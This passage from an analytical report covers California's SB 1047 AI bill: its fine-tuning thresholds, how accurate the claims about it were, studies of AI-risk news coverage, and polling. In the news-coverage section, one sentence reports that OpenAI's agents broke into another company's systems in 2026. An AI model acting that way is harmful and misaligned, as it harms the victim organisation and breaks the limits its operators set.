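The third was the firm's count of three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4. That threshold did not apply to these models because their developers had trained them from scratch, and they were below the threshold that did apply, 10^26 operations.

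The law firm Morgan Lewis gave a more sober reading in an August 2024 note for clients, *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers*, which said the requirements were less likely to affect startups, "at least in the near term".

No university was training models on this scale, and the bill may not have covered public universities, because it applied to a "person", which it defined with a list ending in "any other nongovernmental organization".

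### What a small company would have owed

An example shows how much the fine-tuning rules changed. Suppose a large company publishes an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and $200 million to train. A small company downloads the model and fine-tunes it to summarize medical records, spending $500,000 and using 5 × 10^23 operations. A much richer company spends $40 million fine-tuning the same model, using 4 × 10^25 operations.

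| Text | Fine-tuning that made a company responsible for a new model | Small company | Rich company |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16 | None, however extensive | No duties | No duties |
| June 5 | More than 25 percent of the original computing power, here 5 × 10^25 operations | No duties | No duties |
| June 20 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | No duties | A developer's full duties |
| Final | At least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million | No duties | A developer's full duties |

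The May text classed any modified copy of a model as a "derivative model" and exempted derivatives from the main duties. The small company would not have had to write a safety protocol, certify anything or report incidents. Mowshowitz said that if someone builds on Meta's largest Llama model, for example, "the safety question is Meta's".

The rich company would have had no obligations either, and that was the real flaw in the May text. Brookings notes that a company could keep altering someone else's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. The May text therefore put too little responsibility on large companies that modified models and too much on the companies that had published them, while opponents were warning about the burden on small companies that modified them.

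The 25 percent rule was meant to fix this, and Mowshowitz called it "the big fix" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. But under the rule, the larger the original model was, the more work someone could do on it before becoming responsible. The fixed threshold of June 20 removed that problem.

Under the final text, the small company would again have had no duties as a developer, so it would not have needed an auditor, a shutdown plan or a signed statement for the attorney general. The final text also added two protections for the company: no agency could lower the $10 million minimum, and only the company's own fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. Calvin explains that an open model may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release, so a company that downloaded it might otherwise have passed the threshold without knowing.

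The small company could have been sued for negligence if its product hurt someone, with or without SB 1047. Its main risk from the bill was that the large company might have decided not to publish the model.

The final text also contains what looks like a drafting mistake. It defines a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes the small company's version, but also the copy whose safeguards were removed with $2.50 of fine-tuning. The legislature can't have intended this, since the same text requires developers to test for the risks of later modifications. A court might have had to decide how to interpret the definition.

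### How accurate were the supporters?

In his July letter, Wiener accused Y Combinator and a16z of "highly inflammatory distortions", but he also clearly misstated the bill himself. He wrote that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The June text did not require a catastrophe. According to the committee's staff, an "imminent risk or threat to public safety" was enough for several remedies, and Brookings says the attorney general could at the time sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred.

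The statement would also have been wrong about the final text, which allowed fines for harms far less severe than a catastrophe and court orders before any harm had occurred. Brookings also gets this slightly wrong, writing that the state could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred.

Supporters called the bill "light touch," which is a judgment, but they backed it with claims we can check. Wiener wrote that developers would not need "permission or a license from the government" to release a model. The committee's staff also denied that the bill created a licensing regime. Yet the amendments the staff proposed in June would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. Wiener's sentence was technically correct because the auditor would have been private, but a company that needed the certificate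 to release a product would call it a license. By August an annual audit had replaced the certificate, which made the supporters' description accurate.

The claim that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups" was nearly right. But coverage depended on the model's cost rather than the company's size, so a well-funded startup that spent $100 million on one training run would have been covered. The bill also placed duties on operators of very large computing clusters, even if they did not develop AI. The smallest cluster covered could have performed 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed.

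Supporters were least accurate when they said the bill only required what companies had already promised, since those promises did not include audits, sworn certificates or fines. The June text also required companies to publish a uniform price schedule for access to their models, which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Wiener usually made this argument only about testing, and there it was true of the companies that had signed the commitments, but the public could easily have taken it to describe the whole bill.

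The opponents' worst claims were further from the bill's text than the supporters' worst claims, and they were more frightening. Y Combinator's letter would have made a founder who believed it fear prison, while Wiener's letter somewhat understated the power the bill gave the attorney general.

### How the arguments changed the bill

Calvin's overview presents the August amendments largely as answers to objections, and some of those objections were sound. a16z had complained that competitors could obtain a developer's safety documents through public records requests, and the final text exempted the documents from such requests. Startups and larger companies had objected to the price schedule, and the amendments removed it.

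Other amendments responded to false claims. Brookings believes that talk of "guaranteeing" safety probably helped remove the reasonable assurance standard, and that the bill changed partly to accommodate opposition caused by misconceptions. Wiener called the jail claim "categorically false" in July, but in August he removed the perjury penalty behind it. This was sensible for a legislator who needed votes, because the penalty added little to the bill and explaining perjury to every worried founder would have taken a long time.

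Some criticism of the bill described text that had already been amended. On August 15 the eight members of Congress told Newsom that the bill "requires firms to adhere to voluntary guidance" from the federal standards institute, and that this guidance did not yet exist. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Lovely that this was "incorrect on two counts", because guidance did exist and the bill did not require companies to follow it. He was right about the text in print that day, which required developers only to consider such guidance. But until June 20 the bill had ordered them to "implement all covered guidance", including the institute's, and the members were describing that earlier version.

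Lovely's article treats claims like this one as lies that a16z started and respectable people repeated. Some of a16z's claims were indefensible, but "lies" is too simple a label because the bill changed so often. Several false statements made in August had been true, or close to true, in May.

Brookings considers the limit on suing before any harm had occurred to be the most significant amendment. Anthropic had asked for this change based on a correct reading of the bill.

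## How the news covered AI risk and the bill

Few Californians are likely to have read SB 1047, and those who knew about it had mostly heard of it from journalists. Some critics said the press spread panic about AI, while others said it repeated the AI industry's views. Both groups relied largely on examples. Researchers have also analyzed thousands of articles, and their results don't fit either complaint very well.

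### The complaint about panic

In May 2024, the month SB 1047 passed the Senate, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) accused the news media of fueling a "technopanic", an intense public and political reaction to a new technology. Nirit Weiss-Blatt studies tech journalism. Adam Thierer works for the R Street Institute and Taylor Barkley for the Abundance Institute, two policy groups that are wary of regulating AI. All three accept that AI can pose real threats, but they object that existential risk "gets most of the attention, while other risks are downplayed", and that frightened politicians then propose laws that could block useful inventions.

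Their best evidence is about incentives. Newsrooms have lost advertising revenue and staff, so they have a reason to publish more of what people click on. Steve Rose, an editor at the Guardian, reported that "AI worst case scenarios" had drawn five times as many readers as "AI best case scenarios". A column about the race to "God-like AI" was the Financial Times' most-read story on the day it came out, and in June 2023 Time put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover.

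Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors also say that reporters copy one another, write about AI as if it were a person, and let the people with the most extreme views set the terms of the debate. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* similarly complains that the public is getting "the science-fiction version of the AI story".

But the "technopanic" paper's main examples of extreme rhetoric are nearly all essays and opinion columns. One is the Time essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data center. Another is a post in a neuroscientist's own newsletter. Editors chose to print most of these pieces, so the press has some responsibility for them. But they provide little evidence about ordinary reporting, where most people would have learned about a state bill.

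The paper is better on the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in AI development. Two researchers interviewed some of its early signatories and found that most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". A reporter who treated every signature as agreement with the letter's most frightening passages would have misled readers.

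### The complaint about industry

Hanna Barakat, a researcher at a firm that studies the politics of technology, examined whom the New York Times quoted in its AI articles from January through March 2024 (*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked in the commercial tech industry, and the rest came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. She also noticed that the Times tended to call company insiders "experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

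Barakat's figure covers one newspaper over three months, and it doesn't separate articles about new products from articles about whether to regulate the companies that make them. The imbalance matters more in articles about regulation, since an article about a new product will naturally quote the company that made it.

Still, the pattern was there well before ChatGPT. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that in a 2018 study of six British news outlets, nearly 60 percent of AI articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources in that coverage came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, according to Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans,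 2026) compared newspapers with Twitter from 2018 to 2024 and found that newspapers leaned toward AI's components and products, while Twitter users leaned toward the issues it raised.

*Disappointment or hype?*, an analysis of three leading American dailies, found that their tone was mostly cautious. It was more positive when only developers or vendors were talking about their own tools, which suggests that an article quoting industry is less likely to be flattering if it also quotes someone else.

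João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage from 2020 to 2023 in the New York Times and leading Dutch and Brazilian papers. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that rather than simply hyping AI, journalists presented its arrival as unavoidable and only its direction as uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served Big Tech, and that the papers should have given more space to people who call for "radical resistance". That is a political judgment, which content analysis can't settle. But both sides in the fight over SB 1047 shared the assumption that AI was unavoidable, since they took it for granted that companies would go on building frontier models.

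The two complaints are partly compatible, because some of the alarming statements come from people in the industry. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the worst case was "lights out for all of us", a reporter who quoted him was relaying an industry view that was also alarming. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues call this "AI Panic Marketing", because a company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising that power. They point out that the New York Times published a long profile of Anthropic's worried employees on the day the company launched a new chatbot.

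Researchers can't use a count of industry sources to show that coverage was too optimistic, or a count of frightening words to show that reporters were independent of the industry.

### How much of the news was about danger

Coverage became more alarming after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from the six months before and the six months after the release. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Times of India. A program then labeled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as someone giving a warning or something being at risk.

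The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose modestly, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, while the average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842. By these figures, about 300 articles in the first period and 2,260 in the second linked AI with danger in some way. Roughly four-fifths of that increase came from the greater volume of AI news.

The researchers also read 400 of the danger-related sentences themselves, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and was neutral or helpful in many of the rest. It was the source in about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the change came from specific dangers such as fraud, but the share of sentences about vague or very general threats also rose, from about 15 to 29 percent.

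Ryazanov and colleagues call the later coverage "much more alarmist", but "alarming" would be a safer word. Labels for warnings became three times as common, but the period included the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's decision to speak out, and a journalist who writes that Hinton warned about AI is reporting an event. The comparison is also partly between different newsrooms, because Fox News and the five Indian sites had published very little about AI before ChatGPT.

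Headlines from the same twelve months were mixed. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) examined 1,682 headlines from ten American and European newspapers and found that negative sentiment rose by 59 percent after ChatGPT's release. The study also built an index of "AI anxiety" from features such as verbs that treat AI as a person, words about an uncertain future, and question marks. The index rose by 61 percent in regional papers but fell by 7 percent in national ones. Those features did not correlate closely, so the small fall may mean little. The result is still evidence against the idea that the most prestigious papers led a rush toward headlines about mysterious machines.

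*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined which dangers news articles discussed, using 31,252 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the 12,385 articles (about 40 percent) that reported a negative impact of AI, and to sort those impacts into seven categories. The percentages below are shares of these negative articles, and an article could count in several categories.

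In American outlets, 37 percent of the negative articles dealt with socioeconomic or environmental harm, such as inequality, and 31 percent with malicious uses, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Discrimination, misinformation and failures of AI systems each appeared in about a fifth of them. The last category would include a model that escapes human control, but also a chatbot that works badly.

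The researchers also grouped the American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check:

| Risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The table leaves out the three groups in the middle, which published most of the articles. The right-leaning group had only about 460. Attention to socioeconomic and environmental harm also doesn't rise or fall steadily from left to right, since center-right outlets wrote about it most often (40.2 percent).

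The subjects of the articles explain the surprising figures for discrimination. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted the founding fathers as people of color. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color and police who wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. Readers on both sides learned that AI could be unfair, but they would probably have wanted quite different laws against it.

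### How much was about extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, extended the work to 27 countries and gave existential risk its own category. Of the 42,853 AI articles collected, 16,312 reported a negative impact. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 percent of those, or fewer than 3 percent of all the articles. About half of the 16,312 dealt with societal risks, mostly economic harm and deception, and a third with legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination.

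This share is hard to reconcile with the claim that existential risk gets most of the attention. It is a rough estimate, because GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders about how to classify an impact. But even if GPT-4o had missed half of the relevant articles, the share would be below 6 percent.

Two other objections are stronger. The researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they looked for, often because of paywalls, and the missing articles may have differed from the rest. They also counted each article once, however many people read it. If readers prefer worst cases by five to one, existential risk took up a larger share of their attention than of journalists' output. Even then, reading about extinction may not have changed their minds much, since it had only a small effect in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

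Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 percent of their negative articles compared with 6.8 percent. In the six-country study, too, right-leaning American outlets described safety failures in terms of extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about unreliable chatbots. This is surprising, given that opponents in Sacramento portrayed SB 1047 as the work of Democrats who wanted to regulate everything.

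Neither study measures coverage of the harms that SB 1047 listed. The 27-country study grouped instructions for chemical and biological weapons with child abuse material and sexual deepfakes, and the whole category came to 8.3 percent. In the six-country study, left-leaning American outlets very rarely mentioned AI advising terrorists on biological weapons. The two studies drew on the same news database over the same period, so they don't independently confirm each other. But both suggest that a typical reader would have seen far more about jobs, fakes and bias than about the dangers the bill was meant to prevent.

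### Is AI news darker than other news?

If the press were panicking about AI, its articles about AI should be gloomier than its other articles. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) made this comparison using 8,924 articles mainly about AI and 4,000 that came up in the same search but were mainly about something else. The articles came from 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and were published between January 2022 and September 2024.

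Two language models classified each article as negative, neutral or positive and summarized its moral, the lesson a reader might take away. North American articles about AI stood out for morals about risk, skepticism, greed and exploitation. Morals about progress and cooperation were more common elsewhere. So far, these findings support the complaint about panic.

North American articles were much more likely to be negative than articles from the other three regions, whether or not they were about AI. In North America, 33.1 percent of articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8 percent of articles on other subjects. In the other regions, the figures were 12.8 to 14.7 percent for AI and 14.9 to 24.5 percent for other subjects.

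Andrew Piper and Edie Pearman then asked how much of the difference in morals remained after they accounted for this generally negative tone. Before that adjustment, North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to carry a cautionary moral. Among articles of the same sentiment, the gap was 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn.

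The second number depends on an adjustment for sentiment, which can remove part of the caution it was supposed to isolate, because a story that encourages caution may be scored as negative for that reason. Some of the missing ten points may therefore really be about AI. The comparison with other news is simpler and more persuasive because it doesn't depend on that adjustment.

This weakens the complaint about panic. A critic can still say that North American news is too negative and that this affects how people see AI, but then AI companies are getting the same treatment as everyone else, or slightly better. It also isn't obvious that the other regions have the balance right. News organizations in China work under censorship, so their cheerful coverage of a technology the government promotes isn't good evidence that American reporters are too gloomy.

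The tone of coverage also varied widely by subject. Piper and Pearman found that North American coverage of AI was most negative when it touched on politics and more positive on healthcare, finance and computer chips. Articles about SB 1047 were political stories, so they belonged to the most negative category of AI news.

Other studies give different results because they make different comparisons. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) describes research that found American articles about generative AI more positive than those from other English-speaking countries, mostly because of local and specialized outlets. Business reporting seems to be positive in many places. In Denmark, Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classed 47 percent of 498 articles about AI in companies as positive and 32 percent as neutral.

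The large studies of AI risk in the news stop in 2024, and the debate has changed since then. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported an "online panic" after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and posted about it. Millions of people had discovered that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, or higher. The fear came from the researchers themselves, so it would be odd to blame journalists for inventing it. OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's systems in July 2026, so anyone who calls the coverage a panic now has to show that the fear is out of proportion to the danger, which they can't do by counting alarming words.

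### How journalists presented SB 1047

Nobody appears to have published a systematic content analysis of the coverage of SB 1047. A handful of articles can illustrate the choices journalists made, but not how common each choice was.

The best-known example of a conflict frame came from Wiener, the bill's author. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), a Fortune article from July, opened with a clash between people who wanted to make AI safe and people who feared that regulation would stifle innovation. Wiener compared the two sides to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, and Fortune put the comparison in its headline. The comparison was convenient for Wiener because it made him sound like a bystander to the dispute.

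Sharon Goldman wrote that the image of a gang war "belies the seriousness of the issues", and explained the arguments about public trust and regulatory capture. People who saw only the headline would have learned about the feud but not those arguments.

Goldman quoted both camps generously. Wiener, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety defended the bill, while Andrew Ng and a startup founder, Daniel Jeffries, attacked it. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, who fit neither camp, agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable but thought the bill overlooked models built by public bodies, charities and groups of researchers.

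Goldman reported Wiener's mistaken claim that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, and nobody in the article corrected it. This is a common weakness of conflict frames, in which quoting both sides feels like enough even when the bill's text could settle the point.

CalMatters covered a similar dispute better in August, in an article that Local News Matters reprinted. It mentioned Y Combinator's claim about jail, then explained in one sentence that the claim came from a penalty for lying about a model's design or testing. That explanation was more useful than another quotation from each side would have been.

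The reporter began that article by saying that no other AI bill in California that year had attracted more "disdain" from tech companies, founders and investors, but soon turned to the OpenAI whistleblower Daniel Kokotajlo. He believed the bill would have prevented, or brought to light, the company's unapproved release in India. The reporter also noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had sent lawmakers long letters about the bill but said little about its whistleblower protections. The article focused on whether people inside AI companies could speak freely, a subject that Goldman's article did not mention.

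Short descriptions of the bill could tilt a story. A Verge introduction, copied on TechYes' *California ai regulation news stories*, described the bill's requirements as aimed at "potentially existential risks", though the bill never used the word "existential". On the day of the veto, an outlet that the media-bias rating site AllSides (2024) places on the moderate left reported that, under the bill, AI companies would have had to "make sure" that their models did no serious damage. The final text required reasonable care. The outlet's wording sounds like praise, but it describes the guarantee that opponents had warned about.

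Neither sentence looks like deliberate bias. Reporters have to summarize a long bill in a line or two, and "existential" and "make sure" are shorter than an accurate description. Both sentences happened to match how opponents described the bill, even though one came from an outlet that readers might have expected to favor it.

In September, KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* covered the year's AI bills together, including some that had failed. One of these addressed algorithmic discrimination. Another, AB 3211, would have required AI companies to label AI-generated content, and it failed despite support from Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI. Readers of the article would have learned that OpenAI did not oppose every AI law and that SB 1047 was one part of a larger debate.

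At the other extreme, the socialist magazine Jacobin treated the veto as a defeat for democracy and mocked Newsom for treating the dangers of small models as a reason to regulate neither small nor large ones. Improve the News' *Amended California AI Regulation Bill Passes Committee* set the two camps' exaggerated accounts side by side. In one, rich investors were spreading misinformation to protect their profits, and in the other, the bill would "snuff out the AI industry" and hand the field to China.

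### Whose interests stood behind the commentary

Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had helped arrange Yoshua Bengio's op-ed supporting the bill, but did not mention the more important fact that a16z had invested in the startup of Fei-Fei Li, who wrote against the bill.

Li argued that nobody can foresee every use of a model, and readers can judge that point on its merits without knowing anything about her. Her prediction that the bill would hurt universities and "little tech" most is harder to judge that way, because she was asking readers to trust her experience, which included a startup backed by one of the bill's leading opponents.

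Opponents also complained about money. Goldman noted that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to the effective altruism movement, funded the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored the bill. Garry Tan of Y Combinator dismissed a list of the bill's supporters with connections to the movement as "EA just doing EA things". The technopanic paper goes further, attributing fear of AI partly to philanthropy. It reports that the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. It also says Open Philanthropy spent nearly half a billion dollars training and supporting people to work against "rogue AI", including money for think tanks and YouTube channels.

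Sums like these can make an idea more prominent. In an interview that the paper quotes, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, said that work on existential risk from AI had been "very strategically funded". But the funding doesn't show that the idea is wrong, and the two sides had different kinds of interests. A venture capital firm could expect to lose money if the bill hurt its startups, whereas a donor who gives money away because of a belief about AI mainly risks being mistaken.

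Hendrycks questioned his critics' motives in turn, telling Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". That was hard to reconcile with the detailed objections a16z had sent to Wiener, some of which led to amendments. His reply also didn't address who funded his own organization.

Philanthropies now fund some reporting on AI as well. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) begins with a note that a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supported the work. A funder can influence coverage without editing it, by choosing which reporters and subjects to support. Readers can learn from a disclosure that a grant supported an article, but not which other articles went unwritten for lack of funding.

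In this case the grant supported a story about the risks of companion chatbots, so it did not draw attention away from present harms. Commercially funded news has its own biases. Paris Martineau, a technology reporter cited in the technopanic paper, blamed poor AI coverage on falling advertising revenue, small newsrooms and the need for traffic from search engines. Those pressures encourage frightening headlines that are quick to write, while a grant can pay for weeks of reporting on lobbyists in Sacramento.

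## What Californians told pollsters about SB 1047

A May 2024 poll put Californians' support for SB 1047 at 77 percent. By the end of August, one other poll had put it at 70 percent and another at 28 percent. The results differed because the pollsters had described the bill in very different ways, not because Californians had changed their minds that quickly.

### Who asked

Groups that had taken a side on the bill commissioned most of the polls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned the first, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Economic Security Project Action, which calls itself a co-sponsor, paid for questions in YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, used the polling firm Bold Decision. Rosenblatt, a partner at the firm, wrote up the results in *California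 Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024).

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) ran four polls, more than anyone else. AIPI is a think tank that favors regulation, and it says AI needs an organization "to both gauge and shape public opinion". It had already worked with Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, on the survey behind *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the full July results. AIPI's press release *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* gives those from early August, and The American Prospect reported the late August figure.

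AIPI wrote its September poll questions with Dean Ball, the policy writer who opposed the bill. The results are in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

The Latino Community Foundation (2024), which supported the bill, asked Latino voters about AI. The only poll from people with no evident stake in the bill was the University of Southern California's *State poll* (2024), an election survey in which political scientists from USC and two state universities asked about SB 1047.

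| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample and reported margin of error | How the pollster described the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | May 18–22 | 800 likely voters, phone and online, ±3.5 | Safety tests and safeguards; no argument against | 77% | |
| AIPI, published by the Future of Life Institute | July 9 | 1,000 Californians, online, ±5.2 | Safety tests and liability; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
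| AIPI | August 4–5 | 1,000 voters, online, ±4.9 | Safety tests and liability | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision for the Chamber, written up by Rosenblatt | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely voters, online, ±3.1 | A new agency, fines on startups, lost jobs; no argument in favor | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, as reported by The American Prospect | Late August | ±4.2 | Safety tests and liability; arguments from both sides | 70% | |
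| YouGov | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, online, ±3.1 | Almost the same as in May; no argument against | 78% | 12% |
| USC | September 12–25 | 1,685 likely voters, ±2.4 | Safety measures for advanced models | 56.9% | 14.7% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely voters, online, ±3.5 | Safety protocols, audits, a state board, lawsuits; arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |
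| Latino Community Foundation | By September 18 | 902 Latino voters, phone and online, ±3.3 | | 75% | |

### How much the wording mattered

In May, David Binder Research interviewed Californians by phone and online. In September, YouGov ran an online survey of registered voters nationwide. The two polls described the bill in nearly the same sentences and found similar support, 77 and 78 percent, despite their different populations and methods and the four months of public argument between them.

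AIPI's early August poll and the Chamber's were both online polls of California voters, conducted four days apart, but the pollsters described the bill very differently. Support was 65 percent in AIPI's poll and 28 percent in the Chamber's.

The 37-point gap is too large to be chance, because the two margins of error combined allow for only about six points. People weren't randomly assigned to the two descriptions, as they would be in a survey experiment, so some of the gap may come from the Chamber's decision to interview only likely voters or to offer "neutral" as an answer. Such details seem unlikely to explain more than a small part of it.

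### What the Binder question left out

Binder told respondents that companies building the "most powerful AI systems" would have to test them for safety risks before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as a power grid shutdown or the creation of biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The attorney general could hold a company accountable if it did not test or add safeguards.

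The question summarized the bill's main duty fairly but left out all the burdens the bill would impose, including the penalty for perjury and the new state division to oversee developers that were in the version in print that week. It also asked people to imagine that a test had already found the danger, and hardly anyone would object to safeguards in that case. The dispute over the bill was about how a company could know whether its model was dangerous, how sure it had to be, and what would happen if a court later disagreed.

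After respondents heard more about the proposal's core provisions, support rose from 77 to 82 percent. The firm presents this as a sign of strength, but its summary doesn't mention telling anyone about the objections. The firm also reports that 86 percent called AI safety rules an important priority for California. Respondents could say so without ranking AI against housing or crime, so the figure is weak evidence of salience.

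The firm's methods were good. It selected people from the voter file, contacted them by cell phone, landline and online, and interviewed in English and Spanish. AIPI's polls were online and in English. So we can trust that about three-quarters of likely voters would have approved of those sentences in May.

After the veto, the sponsors went further and listed "77% of California voters" among the members of a "broad bipartisan coalition", in a statement quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Those voters had only told pollsters that they approved of a short description of a proposal, before most of the important amendments.

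### What the Chamber's question put in

The Chamber's poll began with two neutral questions about how much people had heard about AI and whether they viewed it positively. In the third question, pollsters reminded respondents of Silicon Valley's history and told them that many people expected AI to benefit consumers and that experts thought it could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. That would be more than one new job for every four of the state's 39 million residents. The pollsters then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80 percent of respondents said very or somewhat important.

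Respondents then read, in the question on SB 1047, that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people said "burdensome regulations" like this one would drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. They were then asked for their opinion "given everything you just read".

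Respondents had just agreed that California's lead in AI mattered when they read that a bill threatened it. The question included nothing about safety tests, weapons or cyberattacks, or about why anyone had proposed the bill.

The description was also inaccurate in places. The bill did include a new state body at the time, the Frontier Model Division, but developers would have written their own safety protocols. The bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so very few small startups would have faced tens of millions in fines.

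Denise Davis, defending the poll for the Chamber, told Garrison Lovely, who wrote the American Prospect article, that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted the financial penalties developers might face. The penalties were real, and it was fair to ask voters about them. But the Chamber added the reference to small startups, and the word "bureaucrats" probably didn't come from the bill either. The Chamber could have made a better defense by pointing out that the sponsors' own poll was also one-sided, although what that poll said about the bill was accurate.

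Wiener called the Chamber's question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". The Chamber's poll was a real survey that included a *push question*, whereas a push poll is a campaign tactic in which callers spread a message while pretending to do a survey. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill also told Lovely that the question was badly biased, and was surprised that it produced only 46 percent opposition.

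Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action similarly argued that the Chamber could not get a majority against the bill even with leading questions. Her point is fair, though a quarter of the respondents chose "neutral", which made a majority for either side harder to reach. The 28 percent who supported the bill are more interesting, because they had read only criticism of it.

Rosenblatt also reports that likely voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 may hold back innovation and hurt jobs. None of the five questions he published was about whether respondents had that concern, although the wording of the Chamber's question included the claim that other people did.

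### How the poll reached Politico

Just before the final votes in the legislature, the Chamber got Politico's California newsletter to report its finding that more voters opposed the bill than supported it. The Chamber had not published the full wording, so readers couldn't see what those voters had been reacting to. The item probably ran in *Newsom's scaled-back surrogate role* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024), the issue sent on August 28, the day the Assembly voted. According to Lovely, who had obtained the full results himself, the Chamber added them that afternoon or evening.

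Politico mentioned that other polls had found very different views. Its writers had not answered Lovely's questions before he published. Lovely was sympathetic to the bill, and his article originally suggested that a partner at a16z had seen the data early, a claim the magazine later corrected. But anyone can check his main complaint by reading the poll question.

The question was also partly out of date by the time Politico's readers saw the result. Bold Decision finished its interviews on August 12, and three days later Wiener's amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, the agency that the question had probably referred to. The amended bill, which the Assembly was about to vote on, gave some of the division's work to a new board and an existing agency.

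### Polls that gave both sides

AIPI's July question was fairer. AIPI told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken "appropriate precautions". It then told them that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents thought the bill would create red tape, drive companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers most. Fifty-nine percent of respondents supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. Support was 71 percent among Democrats, 51 percent among independents and 44 percent among Republicans.

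An opponent could still object to parts of the wording. The summary made the bill sound reasonable before presenting any arguments against it, and the opponents' case included the charge that supporters were "fear mongering", which is weaker than their questions about what the law would require. But a voter would at least have learned that the bill was disputed and roughly what the dispute was about.

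AIPI also asked about parts of the bill separately, without presenting arguments. Safety measures had 74 percent support and an emergency shutdown had 73 percent. The Frontier Model Division, the office that would oversee these precautions, had 53 percent support, with 34 percent unsure. The Chamber had led its question with this office, one of the bill's least popular features.

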